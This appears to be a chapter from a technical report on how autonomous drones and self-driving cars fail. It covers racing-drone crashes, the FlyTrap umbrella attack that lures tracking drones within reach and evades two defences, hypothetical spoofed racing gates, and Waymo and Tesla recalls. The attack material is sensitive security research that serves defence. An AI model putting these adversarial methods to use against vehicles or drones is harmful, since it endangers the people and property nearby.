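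These results can also go out of date quickly, because a carmaker can replace the software overnight and may fit a different camera to the same model a year later. It is therefore important to repeat old tests on new versions, but outsiders can't do this for the most systematic study, by Wang and colleagues, because it doesn't reveal which model produced which result. Under their agreement with the manufacturers, they named five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), of which they had tested four. They told the maker of C2 about the two patterns that hid stop signs from it, but an owner of one of the five models can't tell whether theirs is C2 or whether the maker has since fixed the problem.

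## Racing and tracking drones in flight

At 100 km/h, a racing drone whose camera takes 90 pictures a second moves about 31 centimetres between pictures. Fast flight also blurs the images, shakes the sensors and leaves less time to correct a mistake. Speed alone can therefore make a racing drone fail, even if nobody attacks it.

A race is still a milder test than a search for failures, because teams choose how fast to fly and the organisers want some drones to finish. At a practice session before the April 2025 championship in Abu Dhabi, most teams struggled with the ladder-up, a climbing manoeuvre, so the organisers left it out of the final track. A search program like SADA's would have kept it and looked for even harder conditions. The main time trial also encouraged risk. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* reports that each team had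 two 15-minute slots per round and only its fastest run counted, so a crash on any other attempt mattered little.

### From Swift to the 2026 final

In 2022, Swift, a drone developed by Elia Kaufmann and colleagues, became the first autonomous drone to beat champion pilots in head-to-head races. It estimated its motion with a stereo camera and corrected the drift in that estimate whenever it detected a gate. In *On Your Own*, Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025) calculate from the published recordings that Swift's best lap was only slightly faster than the best human lap, at 5.11 seconds compared with 5.19. Swift raced without outside help, but its developers had used a motion-capture system of cameras around the room to model the errors in its position estimates.

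Bosello and colleagues, at Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII), showed that a drone could come close to this standard without motion capture. In a hangar, their drone averaged 6.02 seconds a lap, against 5.80 for Minchan Kim, a world champion. Its lap times were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 0.06 seconds against Kim's 0.40.

MonoRace won in Abu Dhabi in 2025 without motion capture at any stage. The official results list no finishing time for any of the three human champions it beat in the knockout heats, presumably because they didn't complete both laps. They also list no time for MonoRace in the final, but it finished its first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds. Two of the pilots took 19.14 and 19.71 seconds when they later raced each other. The drone was clearly faster, although the humans' failure to finish also helped it win.

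At the next championship, in January 2026, TII's own team set the fastest autonomous lap, 12.032 seconds, compared with 12.832 for the Delft team that developed MonoRace, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). TII's drone then met Kim in a best-of-nine final. They won four heats each, and in the ninth the drone clipped a gate and couldn't recover, according to DroneDJ's *Humans vs. AI drones*. A single deciding heat is weak evidence of which of them was better.

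Kim's tactics give some evidence of the drone's weakness. Dajani (2026) reports in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* that in the early heats Kim often let the drone lead and flew clean laps behind it until it crashed. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the losing team, said that Kim could recover from a fall but the drone could not.

### What made MonoRace crash

MonoRace's most serious fault was in its accelerometer, which could measure up to 16 g. The motors could produce only about 7 g of thrust, but vibration pushed the readings past the limit. The sensor then gave erratic values, which the Kalman filter used to update its position estimate, and within moments the estimate no longer matched the drone's actual position. This happened mostly in the split-S, in which a drone flies through an upper gate and dives back through another directly below it. It also happened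 in a fast, sharp turn at the start of the second lap.

Bahnam and colleagues fixed this in software. A physics model of the drone predicts its acceleration from its motor speeds and motion, and the software compares this prediction with the measurement. When

$$\lVert a_{model} - a_{measured} \rVert > 22 \text{ m/s}^2$$

the filter uses the predicted acceleration instead. The threshold is a little over 2 g. The filter also becomes less confident in its own position estimate, so the camera's corrections count for more. When the team applied the corrected filter to the recording of a split-S crash, it traced the drone's path into the lower gate, which the original filter had missed.

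The repair replaces a bad measurement with a model's estimate, which can also be wrong. A chipped propeller, for example, would change how the drone accelerates. Bahnam and colleagues don't report testing the repair on a damaged drone.

The second fault was in the wiring. The organisers had built the drones with long camera cables that bent under high thrust and touched other hardware, including a storage drive that gave off electrical noise. Over ten recorded flights, this corrupted between 8% and 75% of each flight's images. Two flights ended in crashes, one after the camera failed completely and the other with 75% of its images corrupted.

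Before the team fixed the hardware, three layers of software kept most of the flights in the air. The network that finds gates ignores corrupted parts of an image. A second step discards corners that don't fit the expected outline of a gate, and the Kalman filter rejects positions too far from its estimate. These checks work well when bad images are useless and the occasional good one gets through, but less well when images are wrong yet plausible.

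There was no such fix for MonoRace's collision in the four-drone race. The drone had taken off first and was flying more than twice as fast as the slowest drones, so it had to overtake rivals that it couldn't detect. Bahnam and colleagues leave detection and avoidance to future work, partly because both would add to the computing load.

The camera's flexible mount also shifted after impacts and repairs. Small changes in camera angle had made the driving policies in SADA fail. To measure the shift, the team flew a lap after each repair with one of the safer controllers, then searched for the camera angles that best lined up the gates in the images with the gates on the map. In ten simulated flights that started with errors of up to 2°, the search reduced the average error to between 0.14° and 0.71°, depending on the angle.

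### How much three good flights prove

Bahnam and colleagues trained several controllers and named each after its best time. M23, the slowest and most reliable, completed 38 of 43 flights. M17, which won the time trial, completed five of seven.

Both of M17's crashes came from the saturated accelerometer. It had two successes and two crashes before the repair, then three successes in three flights after it. The paper gives these as success rates of 50% and 100%, but three flights can't establish a rate of 100%. If each flight fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of three successes in a row is (1 − p)³. The largest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

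$$(1-p)^3 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.63$$

The repaired drone could therefore crash on as many as 63% of its flights, more than the 50% before the repair. To bring this upper limit below 10%, the team would have needed 29 flights in a row without a crash.

The comparison between the two sets of flights is also weak. If the repair had done nothing and the two crashes had fallen at random among the seven flights, there would have been a 29% chance of both falling in the first four. The recording of the split-S crash is better evidence for the repair because it shows the cause of the failure and the corrected filter handling it, though it doesn't rule out other faults in the drone.

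By the same kind of calculation, M23's failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 23%. Most of its five failures came from development or hardware problems, so the finished system may do better. But later drones will also have hardware faults, such as loose cables, so it isn't obvious that hardware failures should be left out of the rate.

### Simulated laps and simulated crashes

The team also flew each controller 100 times in simulation, varying every property of the drone by up to 30%. The average simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but the simulated crash rates were less reliable. All the controllers succeeded in roughly 90% of simulated flights, including M17, which completed 71% of its real flights.

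Seven real flights are too few for that gap to mean much on its own, but its cause is more important. Bahnam and colleagues report that their simulator doesn't accurately reproduce errors in the camera-based position estimates, and that those errors caused some of the real crashes. In Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*, Guido de Croon, one of the researchers, says that training left out vision altogether. The control network received a position and speed, which separate software supplies in a real flight.

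Such a simulator can be expected to predict lap times well, because they depend mostly on thrust, drag and the route, which it models, and small errors tend to average out over a lap. A crash, however, can result from a single bad estimate at the wrong moment.

M23's real success rate of 88% is close to the simulated 90%, but the failures had different causes. The simulated crashes came from variations in the drone's physics, while most of the real failures came from development and hardware problems. The two rates agree largely by coincidence, and a team that relied on the agreement could fix the wrong problem.

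### Failures on other teams' drones

The team from KAIST, a South Korean university, came third in the 2025 time trial with a top speed of 12 m/s. In its last slot, it tried 14 m/s, which it had never tested. The drone finished the first lap a second faster than before, then hit the first gate of the second lap in a sharp turn. Its average distance from the planned path had risen from 0.35 to 0.46 metres. A drone 0.3 metres wide has only about 0.6 metres of room on either side when it flies through the centre of a 1.5-metre gate, so a modest increase in the average can make the largest deviations big enough to cause a crash.

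KAIST's gate detector was also unreliable when the team first arrived, partly because it shared a camera with the program that tracked the drone's motion. Short exposures reduced blur for the tracking program but made the images too dark for the detector. The hall also looked different from the places where the team had collected its training images. Adding pictures from the hall to the training set solved most of the problem, although practice was limited to 30 to 60 minutes a day.

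By 2026, KAIST had a drone that reached 20.9 m/s. *Robust Tightly-Coupled Filter-Based Monocular Visual-Inertial State Estimation and Graph-Based Evaluation* breaks down the error on its fastest flight. The position estimate was off by 0.152 metres, and imperfect control took the drone another 0.370 metres off its planned path. The combined error was 0.402 metres, so control accounted for about 85% of the squared error. MonoRace's crashes, by contrast, came mainly from bad measurements. The two results may be compatible, because the KAIST figures come from a successful flight, and the errors in such a flight may have little to do with what causes a crash.

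The same paper reports that when the team reprocessed a flight with a version of the filter that gave equal weight to every gate detection, the estimated path soon drifted off the track. The version they raced with gives less weight to detections that differ greatly from its forecast.

Both human pilots and autonomous drones had trouble with other drones nearby. In Bosello and colleagues' hangar tests, three of the autonomous drone's four crashes were collisions with Kim's drone, and Kim kept flying after two of them. The autonomous drone's consistency was a disadvantage here, because it followed its planned line whether or not another drone was in the way. Al Shehhi said that even without a collision, disturbances from a nearby drone can affect the sensors and make the AI lose control. Kim also complained of "dirty air", but he could adjust to it.

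| Drone and setting | Attempts | Failures | Reported causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoRace, controller M23 | 43 flights | 5 | Mostly development or hardware problems |
| MonoRace, controller M17 | 7 flights | 2 | Saturated accelerometer |
| Bosello and colleagues, own sensors only, motion-capture arena | 6 laps | 0 | None |
| Bosello and colleagues, hangar | 45 laps | 4 | Three collisions with Kim |
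| Multi-drone races, 2025 | 8 drones | 6 | Two crashed in the first race; nobody finished the second |
| Four-drone race, 2026 | 4 drones | 3 | Two clipped gates; one flew off course |

The drones did much worse in groups, though the comparison is rough because some results are for flights and others for laps, and each team counted in its own way. None of the 2025 teams had a collision-avoidance system. KAIST came second in its race by keeping its usual settings and hoping that differences in speed would keep the drones apart.

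In their press release, the organisers describe the 2026 multi-drone races as tests of collision avoidance and credit the Delft team's victory in the main race to strong planning. Dajani describes a four-drone race at the same event in which only one drone completed the track. If this was the race Delft won, the team may have needed to do little more than avoid a crash in the first few seconds.

### Training on harder tracks

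MonoRace's controllers trained on a harder version of the course than they raced on. The simulator treated the drone as a point and shrank the opening of each gate from 1.5 metres to between 0.40 and 0.55 metres. M23, which trained with the smallest openings, had to pass within 0.2 metres of the centre in training. On the real track it could pass within about 0.6 metres, which gave it a margin of 0.4 metres for errors in its position estimate. M16, the fastest controller, trained with larger openings at most gates and had a margin of about 0.33 metres at those gates.

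The team also varied the drone's properties during training, usually by 40% to 50%. On the fastest real lap, the measured forces sometimes exceeded the 30% range used in the simulated tests, but the drone still finished. This kind of training prepares a controller for a wide range of drones, but because it picks conditions at random, it doesn't search for the combination that would make the controller fail.

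These methods still produce a drone for only one track. Green and colleagues' more general policy failed on about 30% of unseen tracks in simulation but completed all four of their real tracks. Four tracks are too few to show that it flies better in reality, because a policy that fails about 30% of the time would complete all four about a quarter of the time.

Their program changed tracks according to the policy's progress, whereas an adversary would pick the layouts on which the policy does worst. Training on those layouts could speed up learning, but only if the adversary keeps finding different ones. SADA's boosted generator would have worked poorly for this because its five-anchor tracks were almost identical.

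### An umbrella that draws a drone closer

Many consumer drones can follow a person and film them, and police forces use similar drones to track people. In *FlyTrap*, a paper presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Xie, Fakih and colleagues made such drones fly dangerously close to their target. The person being followed only has to open a patterned umbrella and point it at the drone.

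The attack exploits the way these drones usually judge distance. The user selects a person on the screen, and the tracking software draws a box around them. If the box shrinks, the drone assumes that the person is moving away and flies forward until the box is its original size again. A person of size s_h at a distance d₀ fills f·s_h/d₀ pixels, where f is the camera's focal length. The pattern makes the software draw its box around only a fraction r of the umbrella, whose size is s_u. The drone therefore advances to a distance d at which

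$$\frac{f\, s_u\, r}{d} = \frac{f\, s_h}{d_0}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d = \frac{s_u}{s_h}\, r\, d_0$$

If the umbrella is as large as the person and the box covers half of its width, a drone that starts 12 metres away will stop at 6 metres. To pull the drone closer, the pattern has to make the box cover less and less of the umbrella as the drone approaches. Xie and colleagues therefore simulated the approach while computing the pattern, which looks like a series of nested shapes.

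They first tested umbrellas against tracking software they had full access to. Both nested patterns brought the drone within half a metre from all seven starting distances, and none of the simpler patterns did. But someone carried the drone forward by hand until the box had returned to its original size, so the result doesn't account for wind, momentum or the drone's flight control. The tests also used the same person and place as the videos used to compute the patterns.

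The flights with commercial drones are better evidence because the researchers had no access to the software and the drones flew autonomously. Each drone made ten flights.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 80% |

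In a demonstration, Xie and colleagues caught the DJI Mini 4 Pro with a net gun, which has a range of nine metres. They count coming within half a metre as a crash, since the person can then hit the drone with the umbrella. The rates are rough because each drone made only ten flights. A result of six out of ten is compatible with a true rate from 26% to 88%, so the HoverAir isn't necessarily easier to fool than the Neo. The two small drones also had much less distance to cover than the Mini 4 Pro, and Xie and colleagues suspect that they lack the Mini 4 Pro's checks on the tracking result.

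Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. Its pattern was simpler than the nested designs and happens to look like a standing person. The nested designs had done well in the hand-carried tests and were better against the software they were computed for, but they transferred worse to other software. Even the successful pattern had scored only 18.2% on average against unfamiliar research models. That score is strict because it averages over many thresholds for how far the box must shrink, and a drone can come several metres closer without meeting the harder ones.

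The attack also got past defences that look for inconsistencies over time. PercepGuard, which checks whether a box moves like the object it is supposed to contain, caught 60.7% of the basic attacks but only 2.8% once Xie and colleagues included the defence in their optimisation. Another defence, VOGUES, compares the box with the person's pose. It caught 52.4% of the adapted attacks, but it also raised an alarm for 66.3% of ordinary umbrellas, which would make it impractical in rain. A separate distance sensor might work better, because the drone would no longer rely on the box alone to judge how far away the person is.

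The umbrella corrupts a measurement, whereas the written signs in CHAI changed a simulated drone's decision about where to land. A racing drone might be vulnerable to the first kind of attack, because MonoRace also estimates distance from apparent size. If someone replaced a gate with one 20% smaller, it would look 25% farther away than it was. The software would discard the estimate if it differed too much from the expected position, but it allows a larger difference when the filter's uncertainty is high. It would therefore be most likely to accept a false gate after a run of bad images or during a dive that saturates the accelerometer. The racing teams' papers don't test such an attack, so it is unclear how well the existing checks would stop it.

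## What the records of deployed vehicles show

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into closed freeway lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed this to its software, which had failed to recognise the construction zone or had prioritised avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

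In most of the experiments described so far, someone set out to make a system fail. The records of vehicles in service show failures that nobody tried to cause. Many of these records come from the United States, where companies must report certain crashes and file a public notice when they recall a vehicle or its software.

### What the crash reports capture

Since 2021, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has required manufacturers and robotaxi operators to report crashes under its Standing General Order. According to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*, the two main conditions are that the driving system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, and that the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. A crash that deploys an airbag also meets the second condition, according to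 PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*. A crash still meets the first condition if the system switches itself off just before impact, as Autopilot did at Mark Rober's painted wall.

Robotaxi operators also report minor crashes. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a June report of a Waymo colliding with a bus at the exit of a parking lot in Austin, Texas. The operator's report gives the speed as 5 mph, confirms that the automated driving system was on and lists no injuries, but the public version omits the day and the street.

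The order was due to expire in April 2026. In a May notice, *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, NHTSA sought approval to collect the reports for another three years. It has also announced plans for a permanent rule.

Crash reports can take days or months to reach NHTSA. When a Waymo vehicle hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Tesla did not file its report on a fatal crash of 28 November 2023 until 27 June 2024, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes some may have gone unreported as a result.

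A company can also leave the most important fact out of its report. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but its software had classed the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits that month, and Cruise recalled its 950 cars for a software fix. It later admitted to filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

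A crafted attack could easily go unnoticed in this system. Someone could put an adversarial pattern on a stop sign and cause a robotaxi to run it. If the car hits nothing, the company doesn't have to report anything. If it crashes, the company writes the account from its own data, and if the detector missed the sign, the log won't show one. The failure would look like an ordinary detection error unless an engineer studied the video or visited the junction while the pattern was still there. A projected image would be gone by then. Outsiders can't easily check the site, because the public report may not name the street. The scattered points from a laser attack on a lidar might be easier to spot afterwards, but only if the company has kept the raw data.

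### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras alone, so glare, fog or dust can block its view of the road. Separate software is meant to detect when the images are too poor and warn the driver. In October 2024, after four reported crashes, NHTSA began investigating whether that software does so.

By March 2026, NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. It learned of two from Tesla and the rest from crash reports or the media. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. In some, it also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

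The camera-only model in *Safe2Drive* also failed in simulated storms, but in the Tesla crashes, the software that should have detected such a failure did not. This weakens the argument that the driver is responsible, because a driver who gets no warning may not know that the system is no longer working properly.

Tesla began work on an update the day after it reported the fatal crash. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, Tesla announced "direct photon counting", which it said eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. Nearly a year later, NHTSA still didn't know which vehicles had the updated system.

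NHTSA (2026) has since upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. In a July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency asked how far FSD can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver. It also demanded all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, so the document could show what its engineers expected to lose. The investigation was still open in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

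A crash rate can't be calculated from nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles without knowing how many miles the vehicles drove. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the miles driven each month in each driving mode, but even those figures wouldn't show how many of the miles were in fog or glare.

It is often unclear whether the system was on. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed freeway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but Digital Trends notes that investigators had not confirmed this. Redaction is a related problem. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that federal records listed one of Tesla's systems as engaged in all three crashes, but that the records were so heavily redacted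 that it is hard for the public to learn much from them.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo robotaxis stopped for these buses but then drove on while children could still be crossing.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature that keeps the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and moved off to clear the road.

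The planner failed with the bus in full view, so testing the detector alone would have missed this. Adaptive stress testing that compared the old and new releases would have suited this fault better, but only if the scene included a stopped school bus.

The first known incident was on 22 September. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. Media reports prompted the investigation, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The reporting order had not revealed the problem because there was no crash to report.

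Austin's school district counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were arriving at or leaving school. Five of the violations happened after Waymo assured the district in a 5 November letter that software updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may still have been running the old software, since the rollout lasted until 17 November.

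That can't explain what happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

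The assistant therefore made the immediate error, although the vehicle's software should have been able to resolve the question from its own sensor data. The board has not yet determined the probable cause. It later added another incident, from 25 March, to the same investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. The safety engineer Phil Koopman had already concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall didn't fully fix the problem.

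On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus incidents had happened after the company said its fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. About seven months without a citation is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car gets a citation only if someone records the violation.

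### Flooded roads, closed lanes and a hidden police officer

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas (Transport Topics, *Waymo Issues Robotaxi Recall After San Antonio Flood Incident*). The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As with the school buses, the error was in the car's decision rather than its perception.

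As an interim remedy for the 3,791 vehicles, Waymo narrowed their operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where the flood risk was high. This was a reasonable first step, but it depends on predicting where the water will be. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The April restrictions had covered only higher-speed roads, which may be why they didn't prevent this. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall that month.

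Failures involving closed freeway lanes have been harder to fix. The figures for the autumn come from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* and the earlier ones from Waymo's recall report.

| Dates in 2026 | Incidents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six in Phoenix, where cars drove past ramp closure signs | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures |
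| 18 May | Seven in the Bay Area, where cars drove between cones | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began to return on 25 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven in closed lanes | California banned driverless freeway trips, and Waymo stopped them nationwide |

The June update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones and gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards. On 5 November, three Waymos still entered an active construction zone near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco, until an officer swerved in front of it (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard". The state's freeway ban will last until Waymo shows that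 its corrections work, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

A fix for known failures may not cover new ones, as with planners retrained in simulation. Construction crews keep producing new arrangements of cones, signs and lorries, even though they aren't searching for weaknesses. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo said on 20 November it was still working on the remedy for closed lanes.

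A second recall that week concerned police hand signals, and this failure did cause a crash. On 8 May a Waymo stopped for an officer directing traffic. Passing vehicles briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and crashed, according to AutoSpies. The car needed to keep the officer's instruction in memory, much as some production cars do with signs, but apparently it either had no such memory or overrode it. Waymo completed an update on 6 November.

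### Cones, crowds and crafted attacks

Stopping a robotaxi takes very little skill. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised Cruise and Waymo cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. In February 2024, a crowd surrounded a Waymo in the city's Chinatown and someone set it on fire.

The cone is a real-life version of the harmless objects that PlanFuzz used to make planners stop. The car's reaction is hard to call a mistake, because driving with an unknown object on the bonnet could be dangerous. Making the software less cautious around cones might defeat the prank but would also make the construction-zone problem worse. Neither kind of interference has to cause a collision, so crash reports are a poor way to count either.

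None of the recalls and investigations described above identified a crafted attack, such as an adversarial sticker or false laser pulses, as a cause. If such attacks often caused deaths or serious injuries, investigators would probably have found some, because they examine the worst crashes closely. Attacks that cause a sudden stop or a missed sign without injury could be more common than anyone knows.

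The lack of a known attack is also weak evidence that the vehicles can resist one. A sticker that works 90% of the time causes no crashes if nobody puts it up, and the records don't count failed attempts. Carlini and colleagues suspect that attackers have little financial motive, which would also explain why no attack is known. Attackers could gain a motive long before any sign of it appeared in the records.

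### How a low crash rate can hide a repeatable failure

Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. Potter quotes these figures without giving the mileage or method behind them. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, also claimed 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians (a reduction of about 92%). Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, so its figures are based on a great deal of driving.

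Researchers make this comparison by dividing the fleet's crashes of a given severity by its mileage and setting that rate against an estimate for human drivers, ideally in the same places. The human rate is hard to estimate. Drivers often don't report minor crashes to the police, while robotaxi companies have to report many of theirs, so a raw comparison makes robotaxis look worse than they are. The choice of roads and weather can have the opposite effect. When Waymo withdraws its cars from flood-prone roads or freeways, people keep driving there, and researchers should exclude those crashes from the human rate. Waymo also has an interest in the result, though outsiders can check part of it against the federal crash reports.

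The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data for *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. But crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road. If the crash rate in Los Angeles also fell that year, Waymo's mileage there must have more than tripled.

These rates make it quite likely that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on average. But the rates are a poor measure of how the cars handle school buses or closed lanes, where they broke the law or endangered workers, mostly without hitting anything. For example, the incidents Waymo listed in its school bus recall did not add to its crash rate.

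The average also doesn't show how failures cluster. Human drivers differ, so one person misreading a row of cones is little evidence that the next driver will. Cars in a robotaxi fleet run nearly the same software, so many of them can make the same mistake. Seven Waymos entered closed lanes in one region on one day. Shared software also lets a successful fix reach every car, and Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in under two weeks.

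A fleet's rate of injury crashes per million miles can be written as

$$R = R_0 + np$$

where R₀ is the rate in all other driving, n is the number of times per million miles that the fleet meets one particular situation, and p is the chance of an injury crash each time. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and the fleet has 0.72, or 82% fewer. Both also meet an unusual situation ten times per million miles. It causes an injury crash once in 1,000 encounters for the fleet and once in 100,000 for people. The fleet is then 100 times worse in that situation, yet its overall rate rises only to 0.73, and its advantage shrinks from 82% to 81.75%.

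This holds only while the situation stays rare. Someone who can stage it at will can raise n without changing the software or p. With 10,000 encounters per million miles, the same fleet would have 10.72 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 4.1 for human drivers.

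## From failures found to a probability of failure

A search program creates dangerous situations on purpose, so the share of its runs that end in a crash depends largely on how well it searches. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks in a simulation where a car cuts in front of the truck. They added errors to the car's position as the truck perceived it. The truck crashed in 94.6% of 300 runs when adaptive stress testing chose the errors, but in none of 2,000 runs when the errors were drawn at random from an assumed error model.

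A third method repeatedly trained a generative model on the least safe runs, and about 3% of its runs ended in a crash. Adaptive stress testing produced many more crashes, but the third method's are more worrying because they are more likely under the error model. Their average log-probability was −1,491, compared with −2,870 for adaptive stress testing, which is a factor of about 10⁶⁰⁰ if these are natural logarithms. Adaptive stress testing is meant to favour likely failures, but here it mostly found errors that are almost impossible under the model.

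### The same failures, averaged differently

Let μ stand for the conditions of a run, and let I(μ) be 1 if the system fails under them and 0 if it doesn't. If p(μ) describes how often each set of conditions occurs in use, the probability of failure is

$$P_{fail} = \int I(\mu)\, p(\mu)\, d\mu$$

The attack fooling rate that Hamdi and colleagues report averages over the adversary's own distribution q instead:

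$$AFR = \int I(\mu)\, q(\mu)\, d\mu$$

Training moves q towards the failures, so the failure rate under q could be the same for a system that fails on one trip in ten and one that fails on one trip in a billion.

Importance sampling connects the two integrals. The tester draws n settings from q and gives each failure a weight, which is the ratio of its real probability to its probability in the search:

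$$P_{fail} = \int I(\mu)\, \frac{p(\mu)}{q(\mu)}\, q(\mu)\, d\mu \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(\mu_i)\, \frac{p(\mu_i)}{q(\mu_i)}$$

Suppose a system fails only in one region of conditions, which has a one-in-a-million probability in real use. The search takes half its samples from that region, with conditions inside it in the same proportions as in real use. Each failure then has a weight of 0.000001 / 0.5, or 0.000002. If 500 of 1,000 runs fail, the attack fooling rate is 50%, but the estimated probability of failure is 500 × 0.000002 / 1,000, or one in a million. The estimate has a statistical error of about 3%, and random testing would need around a billion runs to match that.

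The tester doesn't need to know the region's probability in advance, but must calculate p and q for every setting that fails. SADA's fooling rates can't be converted into failure probabilities, because the study has no model of how often each setting occurs on real roads (p), and its GAN produces settings without giving their probability density (q).

### Missed regions and wrong traffic models

The weighted estimate is correct on average only if q is above zero wherever a real failure can occur. Suppose the system in the example also fails in a second region, with a real probability of one in 100,000. If the search never samples that region, the estimate stays at one in a million, although the true probability is 11 in a million. The calculated error is still about 3%, so the problem can't be detected from the data.

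Rarely visiting a failure region causes a different problem. If the search puts one sample in 10,000 in the second region, each failure there has a weight of 0.1. About nine in ten experiments of 1,000 runs will contain no such failure and give an estimate of one in a million. Most of the others will contain one and give 101 in a million. The estimates average to the correct probability over many experiments, but no single estimate is close to it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), a paper on rare language model outputs, calls this under-coverage and warns that the estimate can collapse even while the search finds more failures.

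A search that keeps finding one kind of failure is especially prone to this problem. SADA's boosted generator proposed nearly identical tracks, and Warner and colleagues report that adaptive stress testing was also prone to mode collapse. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that searches for individual failures usually cover only a limited part of the failure space. It derives an error bound for importance sampling that holds for a finite number of samples. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) adapts a mixture of sampling distributions so that different ones can cover different failure regions. The method was accurate for probabilities from one in 100 to one in 100,000, but this was shown only in numerical examples, and the probability of a fatal crash per mile is far lower.

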